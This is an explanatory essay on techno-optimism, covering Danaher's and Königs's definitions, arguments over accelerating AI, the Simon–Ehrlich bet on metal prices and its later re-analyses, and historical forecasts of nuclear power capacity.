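# Techno-optimism and the argument over accelerating AI

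## What techno-optimism claims

Techno-optimism is the view that people can expect technology to make the world much better. Techno-pessimism is the view that they can expect its effect to be bad. Most optimists start from history. Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a summary of a textbook chapter, gives the usual form of their argument: humans are much better off today than ever before, technological innovation is largely the reason, and new inventions ("techno-fixes") can solve many of society's remaining problems. An optimist can admit that some technologies have turned out badly, because the claim is about modern technology as a whole. Critics question how much better off people really are and whether techno-fixes can repair the side effects of earlier technology, though they do not deny that living conditions have improved.

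Since 2022, many of the arguments for acceleration have come from techno-optimism. Acceleration means deliberately speeding up the development of AI or removing whatever slows it. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online that year, favours the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI. Optimism about technology is much older than these arguments, and a person can hold it without wanting AI sooner. What it implies depends on what exactly the optimist believes. Philosophers had given that question little systematic attention until 2022, when two of them published competing definitions.

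### Danaher's definition: the good prevails over the bad

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), John Danaher, a philosopher at the law school in Galway, Ireland, defines techno-optimism as a stance, by which he means a set of beliefs, commitments, desires and intentions. The techno-optimist holds that technology, broadly defined, "plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over ...". Danaher calls this definition "ameliorative", meaning that he intends it to be useful for thinking about technology and that it need not match ordinary usage.

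In *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, Danaher (2023) argues that techno-optimism requires more than the belief that technology makes things better. A techno-optimist must also think that there is more good than bad in the world over the relevant period, and that technology plays a large part in getting it to that point or keeping it there. Danaher illustrates the difference with Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a transhumanist, meaning someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human condition. Sorgner thinks technology has reduced poverty and lengthened lives, and he cites the same trends as popular books by Matt Ridley, Steven Pinker and Hans Rosling. But he also thinks life consists mostly of suffering, with a few short moments of pleasure, and calls himself a "positive pessimist". Danaher asks what "better" is relative to, and finds it odd to call someone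 an optimist of any sort if they believe that life is misery to which technology adds some pleasant interludes.

Techno-optimists differ on when technology makes things good. Presentists think it does so now and futurists think it will do so later, though one person can be both. Optimists also disagree about how far the good outweighs the bad, how certain this is, and how large a part technology plays in it. Danaher notes that someone may be optimistic only about their own life, or about most humans and their successors, or about the whole universe for all time, and that the position gets harder to defend as its scope widens. For example, the second law of thermodynamics is a problem for optimism about the whole universe for all time, but it doesn't affect optimism about the coming decade.

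These differences produce strong, moderate and weak forms of techno-optimism. In the strong form, the good is certain to outweigh the bad by a wide margin, and technology will be the cause. In the moderate form, the good will probably outweigh the bad comfortably, and technology is a leading cause among others. In the weak form, the good probably outweighs the bad, perhaps narrowly, and technology is one of several important reasons. Danaher concludes that the strong forms are not intellectually defensible, but that a modest, "agency-based" version may be. An agency-based optimist emphasizes what people can do to make technology turn out well. This is closer to a commitment than to a prediction, which fits Danaher's choice of the word "stance".

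Anyone defending techno-optimism in Danaher's sense has to fill in an argument template, which has an opening step followed by four premises. The opening step, based on his definition, is that a person is right to be a techno-optimist if the good probably outweighs the bad, now or later, and technology is probably a major reason for that.

- The facts premise: the present or future facts are probably such and such.
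- The value premise: these are the agreed criteria for deciding whether the good prevails over the bad.
- The evaluation premise: by those criteria, and given those facts, the good probably prevails.
- The technology premise: technology probably plays a key role in making this so.

Danaher's own argument that life is good is one example of how to supply the facts and the criterion for judging them. He cites surveys from around the world in which most people report that they are happy and satisfied, and his criterion is a person's own judgement of how life is going. By that criterion, life is on balance more good than bad, and he credits technologies such as central heating, industrial agriculture, antibiotics and electricity with helping to keep it that way.

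One objection to this argument is that the survey figures are averages, and Danaher himself notes that people in poorer regions, especially sub-Saharan Africa, are less satisfied. The philosopher David Benatar rejects the criterion because he thinks common sense misleads people about their own happiness, and that what they call pleasure is relief from a natural tendency to pain. Danaher answers that individuals are the best authorities on how their lives are going. That is reasonable, but it does not refute Benatar, who can reply that a delusion would feel the same to the person who had it. Futurists also face the difficulty that nobody can survey people who do not yet exist.

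The technology premise has a different problem, which is that "technology" can be defined so broadly that the premise is trivial. Danaher's list of helpful modern technologies also includes "democratic constitutionalism and rule of law". If courts and constitutions are technologies, it is easy to show that technology plays a key role in human welfare, because nearly everything people have devised counts. But that argument doesn't show that machines play such a role. Someone who thinks that antibiotics and engines do good only where decent governments distribute and restrain them could accept the same premise and draw very different conclusions about how to govern AI.

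Danaher discusses five critiques: the values critique (optimists measure progress by the wrong standards), the treadmill critique (wants grow as fast as technology can satisfy them), the sustainability critique (the planet cannot support the gains for long), the irrationality critique (optimism is a bias, or goes beyond the evidence) and the insufficiency critique (technology alone is not enough).

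### Königs's definition: the odds are favourable

The philosopher Peter Königs replied the same year. He accepts much of Danaher's framework but thinks the definition picks out the wrong people. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world a much better place is surely a techno-optimist. On Danaher's account, however, whether she counts as one depends on whether she has a view about the total balance of good and bad in the world and thinks technology will tip it. She may never have considered the matter. The result is even stranger for single technologies. A doctor who is optimistic about the gene-editing tool CRISPR expects it to do people more good than harm, but need not think it will decide whether good prevails in the world.

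Königs also asks what a definition is for. People want to know whether to be optimistic about technology because they have to decide whether to let it proceed, regulate it, or halt it. That decision depends on whether technology will make things better or worse. Whether the world ends up good overall is a separate, more philosophical question, because people in a mostly bad world would still have reason to adopt a technology that made it less bad.

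People seldom know for certain what a new technology will do, so they consider several possible outcomes and attach rough probabilities to them. Königs therefore defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that technology's impact/probability distribution is favourable, rather than simply as someone who believes that technology makes things better. The distribution is the range of possible outcomes, with how likely and how desirable each one is. It is favourable if people should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. A techno-pessimist believes that the distribution is unfavourable. Someone can be an optimist or a pessimist in this sense about technology as a whole or about a particular technology.

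Königs illustrates the definition with three scenarios. In the first, a technology is certain to have a positive net effect, with no significant risk of a negative one. Anyone who believes this is an optimist about that technology. In the second, a technology will very probably bring a large net benefit and has a small chance of doing negligible net harm. Someone who believes this is also an optimist, because people should welcome the technology despite the risk. In the third, a technology has roughly an 80% chance of a net positive impact and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Königs counts someone who believes this as a pessimist about the technology, although she thinks it will probably do good. He remarks that if somebody announced that AI would probably improve everyone's life and had a mere one-in-five chance of destroying civilization, listeners would take it for a cynical joke.

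A little arithmetic makes the reasoning visible. Let *G* be the value of the benefit if things go well and *L* the loss if humanity dies out, both measured against the status quo. The expected value of introducing the technology is then

0.8*G* − 0.2*L*,

which is positive only if *L* is less than four times *G*. Someone who thinks the end of humanity far more than four times as bad as the benefit is good will find the odds unfavourable. Königs does not commit himself to this formula, and it would not settle every dispute if he did. Somebody who expected an astronomically large benefit could run the same sum and welcome the technology. Königs concedes that many distributions are hard to judge, and his own example is AI: how small must the risk of extinction be before people should welcome a superintelligent system? Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about that.

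Danaher's template leads to the opposite conclusion about the 80/20 case if it is read literally and applied to a single technology. The optimist has to show that the good will *probably* prevail and that technology *probably* plays a key role in this. If the likely benefit is large enough for the good to prevail, an 80% chance of it satisfies "probably", and the person counts as an optimist. Königs's view is better for deciding what to build, because a small chance of losing everything can outweigh a large chance of an ordinary gain.

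Danaher's definition describes an attitude to the world as it is now. Someone who thinks electricity and antibiotics are the reason life today is worth living, but who dreads advanced AI, is a presentist techno-optimist in Danaher's sense, and it would be misleading to call her hostile to technology. In Königs's sense she is a pessimist about AI, whatever she thinks about electricity. Both descriptions are accurate, but people who argue about AI often use one to dismiss the other. For example, an optimist might cite two centuries of rising living standards to rebut someone who fears AI but never disputed those gains.

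The Oxford University Press chapter describes a "critical approach" whose defenders evaluate each technology individually and refrain from verdicts on technology as such, just as a restaurant critic reviews restaurants and sometimes single dishes but not all the restaurants in the world. Königs's definition for single technologies suits this approach well. The general record of technology still has some use, because someone who must judge a technology that does not exist yet has little to go on except how comparable technologies turned out. The difficulty is deciding which ones are comparable.

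### Optimism as the reasonable default

Both definitions treat optimism as a view that a person could reach by weighing outcomes. Johanna Ahola-Launonen, a research fellow at Aalto University's School of Business in Finland, thinks that such views depend a good deal on social and institutional context. In a paper for the journal *Minerva*, she sorts attitudes to technology into Enlightenment and Romantic forms and finds both among optimists and pessimists alike. According to Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political*, the scheme yields twelve recurring variants. The same person or organisation can combine several of these variants, which are not personality types.

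Enlightenment optimists appeal to science and progress, while Romantic optimists hope for redemption, transcendence or salvation through technology. Ahola-Launonen finds that some of today's strongest optimistic visions mix the two. A speaker may, for example, insist on following the science while describing something like a messiah. She says people in the Enlightenment tradition typically go wrong when they stop revising their commitments as knowledge changes, and people in the Romantic tradition when they turn nature, authenticity or meaning into absolutes.

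Her more consequential claim, about the burden of proof, is that optimism often enjoys what she calls epistemic privilege, meaning that audiences accept it as the rational position before anyone has shown that it is. People in an institution can take a very speculative forecast for sober realism if it fits the institution's norms, and dismiss an equally well-founded doubt as ideological or emotional. Ahola-Launonen acknowledges that this happens only in some settings, and the irrationality critique is evidence that philosophers do not accept optimism uncritically. Optimism may also be true even if people accept it too readily. But if she is right, a forecast's sounding reasonable to investors or ministers is very weak evidence for it, and the track record of similar forecasts is a better guide.

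### Technology, markets and speed

Writers on AI often treat three claims as one: that technology is good on balance, that markets direct it well, and that developers should build AI faster. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

Some critics and some supporters of techno-optimism link it to free markets. Bhalla and Robinson (2023), in *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In*, a response to a manifesto that the technology investor Marc Andreessen had just published, describe techno-optimists as people with a blind faith that market capitalism and technology will solve the world's problems. *techno humanism is techno optimism for the 21st century*, a sympathetic essay on the forum LessWrong, presents individual liberty as the other core tenet of techno-optimism and supports it by praising what free markets have achieved.

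James Hughes is a counterexample. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, an address to a conference in London, Hughes (2026) hopes that AI, biotechnology and robotics can help to build "a post-scarcity world of universal human flourishing". But he thinks this will happen only if democratic movements take control of these technologies. Otherwise, he expects "corporate monarchs" to use them for surveillance and exploitation. He is not a techno-optimist on Bhalla and Robinson's definition. On Königs's definition, whether he is one depends on how likely he thinks the democratic outcome is, which seems right.

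Techno-optimists can disagree about whether markets direct technology well. The standard reason for doubt is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. For example, a factory owner who pays nothing for polluting a river will pollute it too much. An optimist who believes that externalities are large will want taxes, rules or public ownership to direct technology, while another may think that governments make worse mistakes than markets do. Both can still believe that technology is a great good, because their disagreement is about economics and politics.

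Acceleration also needs its own argument, and the LessWrong essay contains a good example. The malaria vaccine RTS,S spent twenty-three years in clinical trials, and the essay attributes six of those years to precautions that the World Health Organization took after other regulators had approved the vaccine. If that account is correct, the delay led to preventable deaths and achieved very little, because the vaccine roughly fit Königs's scenario of a probable large benefit and a small chance of slight harm. This argument for haste applies to AI only if the odds there are similar.

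If the odds of benefit versus extinction are closer to 80/20, an optimist about technology in general has a reason to wait, as long as waiting improves the odds. Most people would accept a ten-year delay for research that cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 1% and left the benefit intact, even if they longed for the benefit. But if the risk would stay at 20% however long anyone waited, delay would only postpone the choice, and if a more reckless developer would build the system in the meantime, delay could make matters worse. So two people with the same hopes for AI can disagree about how fast to develop it because they disagree about what delay would achieve. People can also want speed without being very optimistic, for instance because they fear that a rival country will get there first.

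Many optimists stop short of endorsing acceleration. Mint's *The techno-optimist's agenda must heed the consequences too* supports technology, individual freedom and free markets, but complains that Andreessen's manifesto undermines the cause it seeks to promote. In Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, a founder whose two AI start-ups had sold for $400 million about two years earlier asks for a "third way" between the two positions, with a clear idea of what technology is good for and an awareness of its dangers. Two examples cannot show how common such views are, but they do show that someone can be optimistic about technology, and even favor free markets or have made a fortune from AI, without wanting to build AI as fast as possible.

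### Arrival forecasts and benefit forecasts

Optimists can make two different kinds of forecast. An arrival forecast is a prediction that a technology will exist, or reach a stated level of performance, by some date. A benefit forecast is a prediction that a technology will make people better off in a stated way.

Elon Musk has made both arrival forecasts and benefit forecasts. *The Techno-Realist Manifesto* (Agar and Whatley, 2024) reports his continuing claim that he will soon land humans on Mars. This is an arrival forecast, and anyone could check it if "soon" were replaced with a year. *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036". If this means that everyone will have plenty, it is a benefit forecast. It has a date, but it would be hard to check even in 2036 because people would first have to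 agree on what it means for money not to matter. Kahn reads it as a religious vision of an ideal future rather than an economic prediction.

The two kinds are easy to confuse because people often assume that a technology will bring the expected benefit once it arrives. Agar and Whatley quote David Sinclair, who studies ageing at Harvard University, as saying that it will be easy to cure ageing and cancer. A working treatment would confirm the arrival part of his claim, but how many people lived longer in good health would depend on its price, its side effects and who could get it. In Danaher's template, a successful arrival forecast supports the facts premise, but the optimist must still argue for the value and evaluation premises before concluding anything about the good. A technology may also arrive years late and still do all the good its promoters promised.

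The *Techno-Optimism Archive* (2026), a dataset of examples from old newspapers and magazines, collects predictions that new technologies would cure social, political, moral and economic problems. It is good evidence that each generation has heard such promises, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they came true, because its compilers chose the entries for their optimism rather than at random.

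There is also a limit to what a record of past forecasts can establish. Under Königs's definition, an optimist makes a claim about odds, and one outcome rarely refutes such a claim. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from a technology at 20% and another puts it at zero, and the technology arrives and everybody survives. Both thought survival was likely, so the outcome favours the second person only slightly. If everybody had died, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Such a record can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about prices, dates and living standards, where there are many outcomes and people survive to check the forecasts, but much less about a rare catastrophe.

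## The Simon–Ehrlich bet on metal prices, 1980 to 1990

In 1980, two American academics bet on metal prices. Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, expected raw materials to get cheaper as the world's population grew. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University and the author of *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected them to get more expensive. Simon won the bet. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) notes that most environmental economics textbooks tell the story, and that some people treat it as proof that the world economy has no serious problem with scarcity.

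### Why a shortage might make a resource cheaper

Simon set out his theory in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). More people with higher incomes want more copper, so its price rises. Buyers then use less of it, recycle more and look for substitutes, while mining companies search for new deposits and for ways to work poorer ores. Most people who look for a solution fail, at their own expense, but some succeed, and copper ends up cheaper than it was before the price rose.

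Simon's last step, that the price ends up below its old level, is the surprising one. Economists would expect a high price to increase the supply of copper, which would pull the price back towards where it started. Simon thinks it goes lower because the search for more copper leaves behind knowledge that benefits people who did not pay for it. Suppose copper sells for $1 a pound and a shortage pushes it to $1.50. A company that would not have risked money on research at the old price now does so, and finds a way to extract copper from waste rock for 80 cents a pound. Once competitors copy the method, the price can settle below $1. If the new method had cost $1.20, though, the price would have stayed above its old level. Simon expects the better result because, he says, the prices of all goods have fallen in the long run by every reasonable measure.

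Ehrlich reasoned that the ground holds a limited amount of metals such as copper, that people dig up more every year, and that a growing population would use them up faster. He predicted that this increasing scarcity would drive up commodity prices (Marketplace, 2025). According to Simon, in *Resources and Population* (1996), Ehrlich put the economists' ideas in the same class as the belief that Jack Frost makes the patterns on cold windows.

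Simon replied that Ehrlich was counting the wrong thing, because people want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity, and the useful measure of its scarcity is what they have to pay. He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether to treat the world's resources as a closed system or as one to which people keep adding, and he conceded that the choice between these views "is not subject to scientific test". If he was right, a bet could test each man's predictions for the next ten years but could not settle which view was better.

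The theory also depends on markets. Prices must be free to rise when something is scarce, and people must be able to keep what they earn from a solution. Friedrich Hayek had argued that prices carry knowledge no planner could collect. Simon thought price controls therefore made shortages worse in the long run. As evidence, he compared North with South Korea, East with West Germany, and China with Taiwan, and attributed the freer economy's better performance in each pair to its political and economic system.

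### The terms and the payment

Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period, and Ehrlich, with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the basket held $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices, and Simon would pay the difference if its real price had risen by 1990, while Ehrlich's group would pay him if it had fallen. The group could lose no more than the value of the basket, but Simon's possible loss had no upper limit. *Better lucky than good*, a paper that applies financial economics to the bet, so treats it as a short sale, a trade that makes money if the price of an asset falls. Simon, who compared the bet to "shooting fish in a barrel", was not worried by the risk because he believed that metal prices had been falling throughout human history.

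The parties signed the contract on 6 October 1980, and Ehrlich's cheque for $576.07 was dated 11 October 1990. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put the fall in the basket's real price at 36%. That is consistent with a payment of $576 on a $1,000 basket if the men calculated it in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices rose by nearly 60% over the decade, so the basket would have needed to cost about $1,580 in 1990 to keep its real value, and 36% of $1,580 is about $570. Without adjustment for inflation, the basket cost roughly the same in 1990 as in 1980.

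Accounts differ on which of the five metals became cheaper before adjustment for inflation. Kiel and colleagues write that all five did, and so does Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*. But according to the Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, chromium and nickel rose, though by less than copper, tin and tungsten fell. The size of the cheque supports the Institute's account, because a basket of five metals that had all become cheaper could not still have cost about $1,000. After adjustment for inflation, Kirchner finds all five below their 1980 level.

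The Institute's explanation for the fall in copper's price fits Simon's theory well. Before the 1980s, producers extracted copper from sulphide ores, and then they developed a new method that lowered the price. It is harder to say whether high prices prompted the new method, or whether the other metals fell for similar reasons. The bet was settled on price alone, and Kiel and colleagues list many influences on metal prices that have little to do with long-run scarcity, including recessions, cartels, speculation and political upheaval in the countries that mine them.

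### Other decades and another way to measure price

To test whether Simon's win was mostly luck, Kiel and colleagues used American price data for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008. For each starting year, they took a basket with equal dollar amounts of each metal and calculated how its price changed over ten years, adjusted for inflation with the Consumer Price Index. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, and his average return would have been 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of 84 bets lasting twenty-five years. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was one of the fifteen worst for him, and the best was 1998 to 2008.

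These 99 bets overlap, however, so they are not independent trials. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with a bet from 1951 to 1961, so one long boom can give Ehrlich a run of wins. The record contains only about ten non-overlapping decades. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won in five of the twentieth century's ten decades, and Our World in Data also finds a fairly even split. Neither man would have had a reliable advantage, which weakens the claim that Simon's win proved his theory but gives little support to Ehrlich.

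Pooley and Tupy got a different result by changing the measure of price. They divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers to get a "time price", the number of hours someone must work to buy the basket. In their HumanProgress article, they reported that Simon would have won 54.2% of 110 ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019, with an average return of 2.22%.

The two studies disagree mainly because pay has risen faster than consumer prices. Suppose that, relative to consumer prices, the basket's price rises by 10% over a decade and pay rises by 20%. Ehrlich wins if prices are adjusted using the Consumer Price Index, because metals have become more expensive compared with other goods. Simon wins if time prices are used, because a worker can buy the basket with about 8% less labour (1.10 / 1.20 ≈ 0.92).

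Pooley and Tupy find that the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold from 1900 to 2019 while hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so its time price fell by 87.2%. American consumer prices also rose roughly thirtyfold. Relative to other goods, then, the metals cost about the same in 2019 as in 1900, and nearly all of the fall in their time price came from wage growth. That fall is good news for workers and relevant to whether population growth has made people poorer, but we learn little from it about metals in particular, since the time price of anything falls when wages outpace its price. The contract used inflation-adjusted prices, so Kiel and colleagues stay closer to the original bet.

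Pooley and Tupy also apply a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on a stated date in September 1990. When they remove the years of the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror, 73 bets remain, and Simon wins 69.9% of them. The clause was part of the contract, but applying it this broadly removes some of the best periods for Ehrlich, including the one that ended in 2008. Wars raise commodity prices for reasons unrelated to how much metal is in the ground, but anyone forecasting whether people will be able to afford metals has to allow for wars.

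Kirchner looks at a broader index of 42 commodities and agrees that the winner depends on the dates and the basket. By 2024 only copper and chromium, of the four metals he could follow that far, cost more in real terms than in 1980. He also reports a modest upward trend in the index since 1950. But Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* (2025) cites figures showing that the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, at prices that have barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's forecast, because extraction on that scale should have made the metals much more expensive if depletion controlled their price. There is much less evidence for Simon's own stronger claim, that shortages leave prices lower than before.

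If Simon had lost, he could have argued that the higher prices in 1990 were temporary, because he expected temporary price rises and did not say how long they might last. Ehrlich could also reasonably say that ten years was too short for depletion to take effect. A later bet between Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon about productivity growth raised similar questions about dates.

### The second bet

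After winning, Simon proposed a larger bet and again let Ehrlich choose the commodities and the dates, but Ehrlich declined. In 1995 Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, an atmospheric scientist, made a counter-offer of fifteen bets at $1,000 each, mostly comparing 1994 with 2004. *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* lists them all. Ehrlich and Schneider predicted higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air, more ozone near the ground, and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. They also predicted less cropland, soil, rice and wheat, firewood and ocean fish per person, less virgin tropical forest, and fewer species. The remaining three bets were on more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts with more reproductive disorders, and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

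Simon refused. He wanted to bet on human welfare itself, and he compared the offer to responding to a proposed bet on Olympic performances by offering a bet on the condition of the track. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, the Ehrlichs say they hoped to make Simon retract his claim that all trends were positive, win his money for environmental charities, or show that he would not back up his rhetoric. They also thought betting was a poor way to settle disputes about the human future.

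*Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) worked out who would have won the bets. According to its scores, as reported in Caplan's essay *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven by 2004 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent data, Simon's total rises to three and Ehrlich and Schneider's falls to nine, partly because deaths from AIDS rose as they had predicted but later fell sharply.

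Simon had said he preferred measures such as life expectancy, food supply and fish consumption, including farmed fish. He would have won on nearly all of them. World life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004 and 72.6 by 2018, and fish consumption per person grew by 7% in the first ten years. He would have lost on skin cancer, which became slightly more common. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events largely vindicated Simon's optimism "once again".

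That conclusion depends on accepting Simon's choice of measures. Some of Ehrlich and Schneider's indicators were poor guides to welfare. Land per person, for instance, usually falls when population grows, even if everyone eats better. But deaths from AIDS are as direct a measure of human welfare as life expectancy, and Simon had put "mortality and morbidity" on his own list. His comparison with the Olympics also works less well for carbon dioxide. If a gas does most of its harm decades after people emit it, a ten-year record of life expectancy won't show the harm, and the concentration of the gas is the best early evidence available. Each side picked bets it expected to win, and both were mostly right, because welfare was improving while much of the natural environment was getting worse.

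### What has no price

Much of what Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on has no price. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and fishing crews do not pay for depleting the breeding stock. Simon's mechanism starts with a rising price, so it is doubtful whether it applies to them.

The legal scholars Krier and Gillette (1985) had examined the assumptions behind this kind of optimism ten years earlier, in *The Un-Easy Case for Technological Optimism*. They describe technological optimism as "a term of art, an article of faith, and a theory of politics", and look back at a debate of the early 1970s between optimists and self-described Malthusians who foresaw severe scarcity. In their view, neither side could prove its case, and the optimists won because most people wish to be optimistic.

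Clean air shows why the argument involves politics. When copper gets scarce, its users pay more, so an inventor can sell them a substitute. Smoke is an externality, so factories pay no more as they make clean air scarcer. Their owners gain little by installing a better filter, and its inventor has few customers. The shortage can get worse for decades without prompting the search that Simon describes. A government can create the incentive with a tax, a limit or a legal right to clean air, but then the optimist is relying on governments to notice the problem and act sensibly.

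Simon knew about this. He wanted people to pay the full cost of what they did to others, and he accepted that governments sometimes had to make sure of it, though much less often than their supporters thought. He could also point out that by 1996 air and water pollution in rich countries had been falling for about forty years. He attributed this partly to people wanting a cleaner environment as they become richer. But an individual cannot buy cleaner air as she would buy a better car. She usually needs a law, or an invention that is attractive for other reasons. A coal-burning city around 1905, for example, had to choose between energy and clean air, and cleaner sources of energy later made it possible to have more of both. But clean air has no market price that would guarantee such inventions arrive in time.

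This objection limits how far the success of metal markets can support techno-optimism, but it doesn't refute it. Someone can still be optimistic about clean-energy technology because she expects governments to tax carbon or pay for research. The economist Paul Romer takes a similar view in *Conditional Optimism*. He accepts that greenhouse gases could do great harm and that complacency would be dangerous, but sees "no logical connection between optimism and complacency". Progress depends on what people do, and they have to spend resources to achieve it.

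### Less material in each can, more cans

In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher discusses a broader worry that he calls the unsustainability critique. Human flourishing depends on finite resources, especially energy. If people are using these up, any period in which the good prevails over the bad will end. Most environmental versions of the argument concern the Earth's carrying capacity, meaning how much exploitation the planet can support.

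One reply is dematerialisation, the idea that as technology improves, producers need less material to make the same thing. Danaher takes an example from Andrew McAfee, who got the figures from Vaclav Smil. The first aluminium drinks cans, in the 1950s, weighed 85 grams. By 2011 a can weighed 12.75 grams, because computer-aided design let manufacturers thin the metal without weakening the can. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, McAfee describes the models that forecast collapse around the time of the first Earth Day as an honest effort to understand the rapid growth in resource use.

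Critics answer that the relevant figure is the total amount of aluminium used, not the weight of one can. Each can now uses 85% less, so total use falls only if people buy fewer than about 6.7 times as many cans as before. Alexander and Rutherford, whom Danaher cites, call a fall in material use per unit of output "relative decoupling" and say it is common in particular industries. Absolute decoupling, in which total use falls while the economy grows, is much rarer, and they find that total use is still rising by most measures.

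HumanProgress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports that since the early 1900s annual production has risen by 226% for tin, about 4,800% for tungsten and more than 78,000% for chromium. The article presents this as proof of abundance, but a critic could cite the same numbers as proof of rising exploitation. The optimist has the better case on the metals themselves, since supply has kept up. Total production matters more for side effects, most of all carbon emissions, because the climate responds to the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, not the amount per dollar of output.

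Danaher suggests three replies for the optimist. Technology could support an economy that doesn't need to grow. People could get resources from other planets. Or, as Simon argued, growth could depend on ideas, which are unlimited in principle and let an economy replace one material base with another. Simon also thought the second law of thermodynamics, which some critics cite, was irrelevant to human planning because the Sun supplies the Earth with energy and will last far longer than anyone needs to plan for.

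Simon's argument from ideas is stronger for the next century than for all time. He wrote that not even the weight of the Earth was a meaningful limit to growth. But if copper production kept growing 40-fold every 125 years, in a thousand years it would be more than six trillion times its present level, which no planet could supply. Simon could again reply that people want copper for what it does. The benefits would then have to keep growing long after the tonnage had stopped growing, but so far the tonnage of all five metals has gone up.

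## Forecasts of cheap nuclear and cheap solar power

Simon predicted that raw materials in general would become cheaper, without specifying how. Energy forecasters have to predict what a particular technology will cost and how much of it people will build. In the early 1970s, American officials expected nuclear power to dominate the country's electricity supply by 2000. It ended up supplying about a fifth, and reactors became more expensive. Climate researchers made the opposite mistake about solar power, whose cost fell several times faster than their models had projected.

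### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known nuclear forecast came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear research. In 1954 he told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted much longer lives, fast and safe travel, and an end to great famines.

Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which the AEC was studying in secret, not fission, the splitting of atoms that powers today's reactors. Thomas Wellock, who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. The speech was about fission, and when reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". In 1955, by contrast, he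 called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself, since a serious government body ought not to make predictions. The power industry disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. This was a good objection, since somebody would have to pay for the power station and the wires even if uranium were free. Strauss compared his cheap electricity to unmetered water, so he may have imagined a flat charge rather than free power. But a flat charge would also have to cover the cost of building reactors, which turned out to be the problem.

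### Official forecasts of nuclear capacity

The government's capacity forecasts are better evidence of what experts believed than one man's speech. In 1972 the AEC estimated that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. That meant roughly a thousand large reactors, at about 1 GW each. The country had 99 GW in 1994 and, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, the same amount in 2003. The AEC's forecast was therefore about eight to fifteen times the actual capacity.

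Forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 became less accurate between 1962 and 1971. According to figures compiled in the 1970s by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the forecast rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 95 GW in 1966 and 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was somewhat more than 50 GW, so the 1962 forecast was the closest. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, noticed in 1967 that the top of each forecast range from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tended to become the bottom of the next.

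Forecasters had some reason to be confident. American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. But Westinghouse and General Electric had won early customers by selling plants at fixed prices, and then faced large unforeseen costs. Utilities wanted reactors at those prices, but their early orders did not show that anyone could build them so cheaply.

The forecasters also overestimated how much energy Americans would use. *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (Lane, 1977) reviewed forecasts that assumed past growth would continue. They averaged 192 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) for 2000, but the country used about 99. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences says forecasters made such errors because they extrapolated from years of cheap oil and did not foresee later price shocks and gains in efficiency.

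Lane preferred the lower forecasts that came out after the 1973 oil embargo, but he was still far too optimistic about reactors. In a companion report, *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (1977), he found that estimates of nuclear energy in 2000 ranged from 3 to 94 quads, too wide a spread to average. He settled on 43.7 quads, enough for two-thirds of the country's electricity. Reactors supplied about 8. Two scenarios from the Ford Foundation, at 3 and 11 quads, came much closer than the government's lowest case of 35.5.

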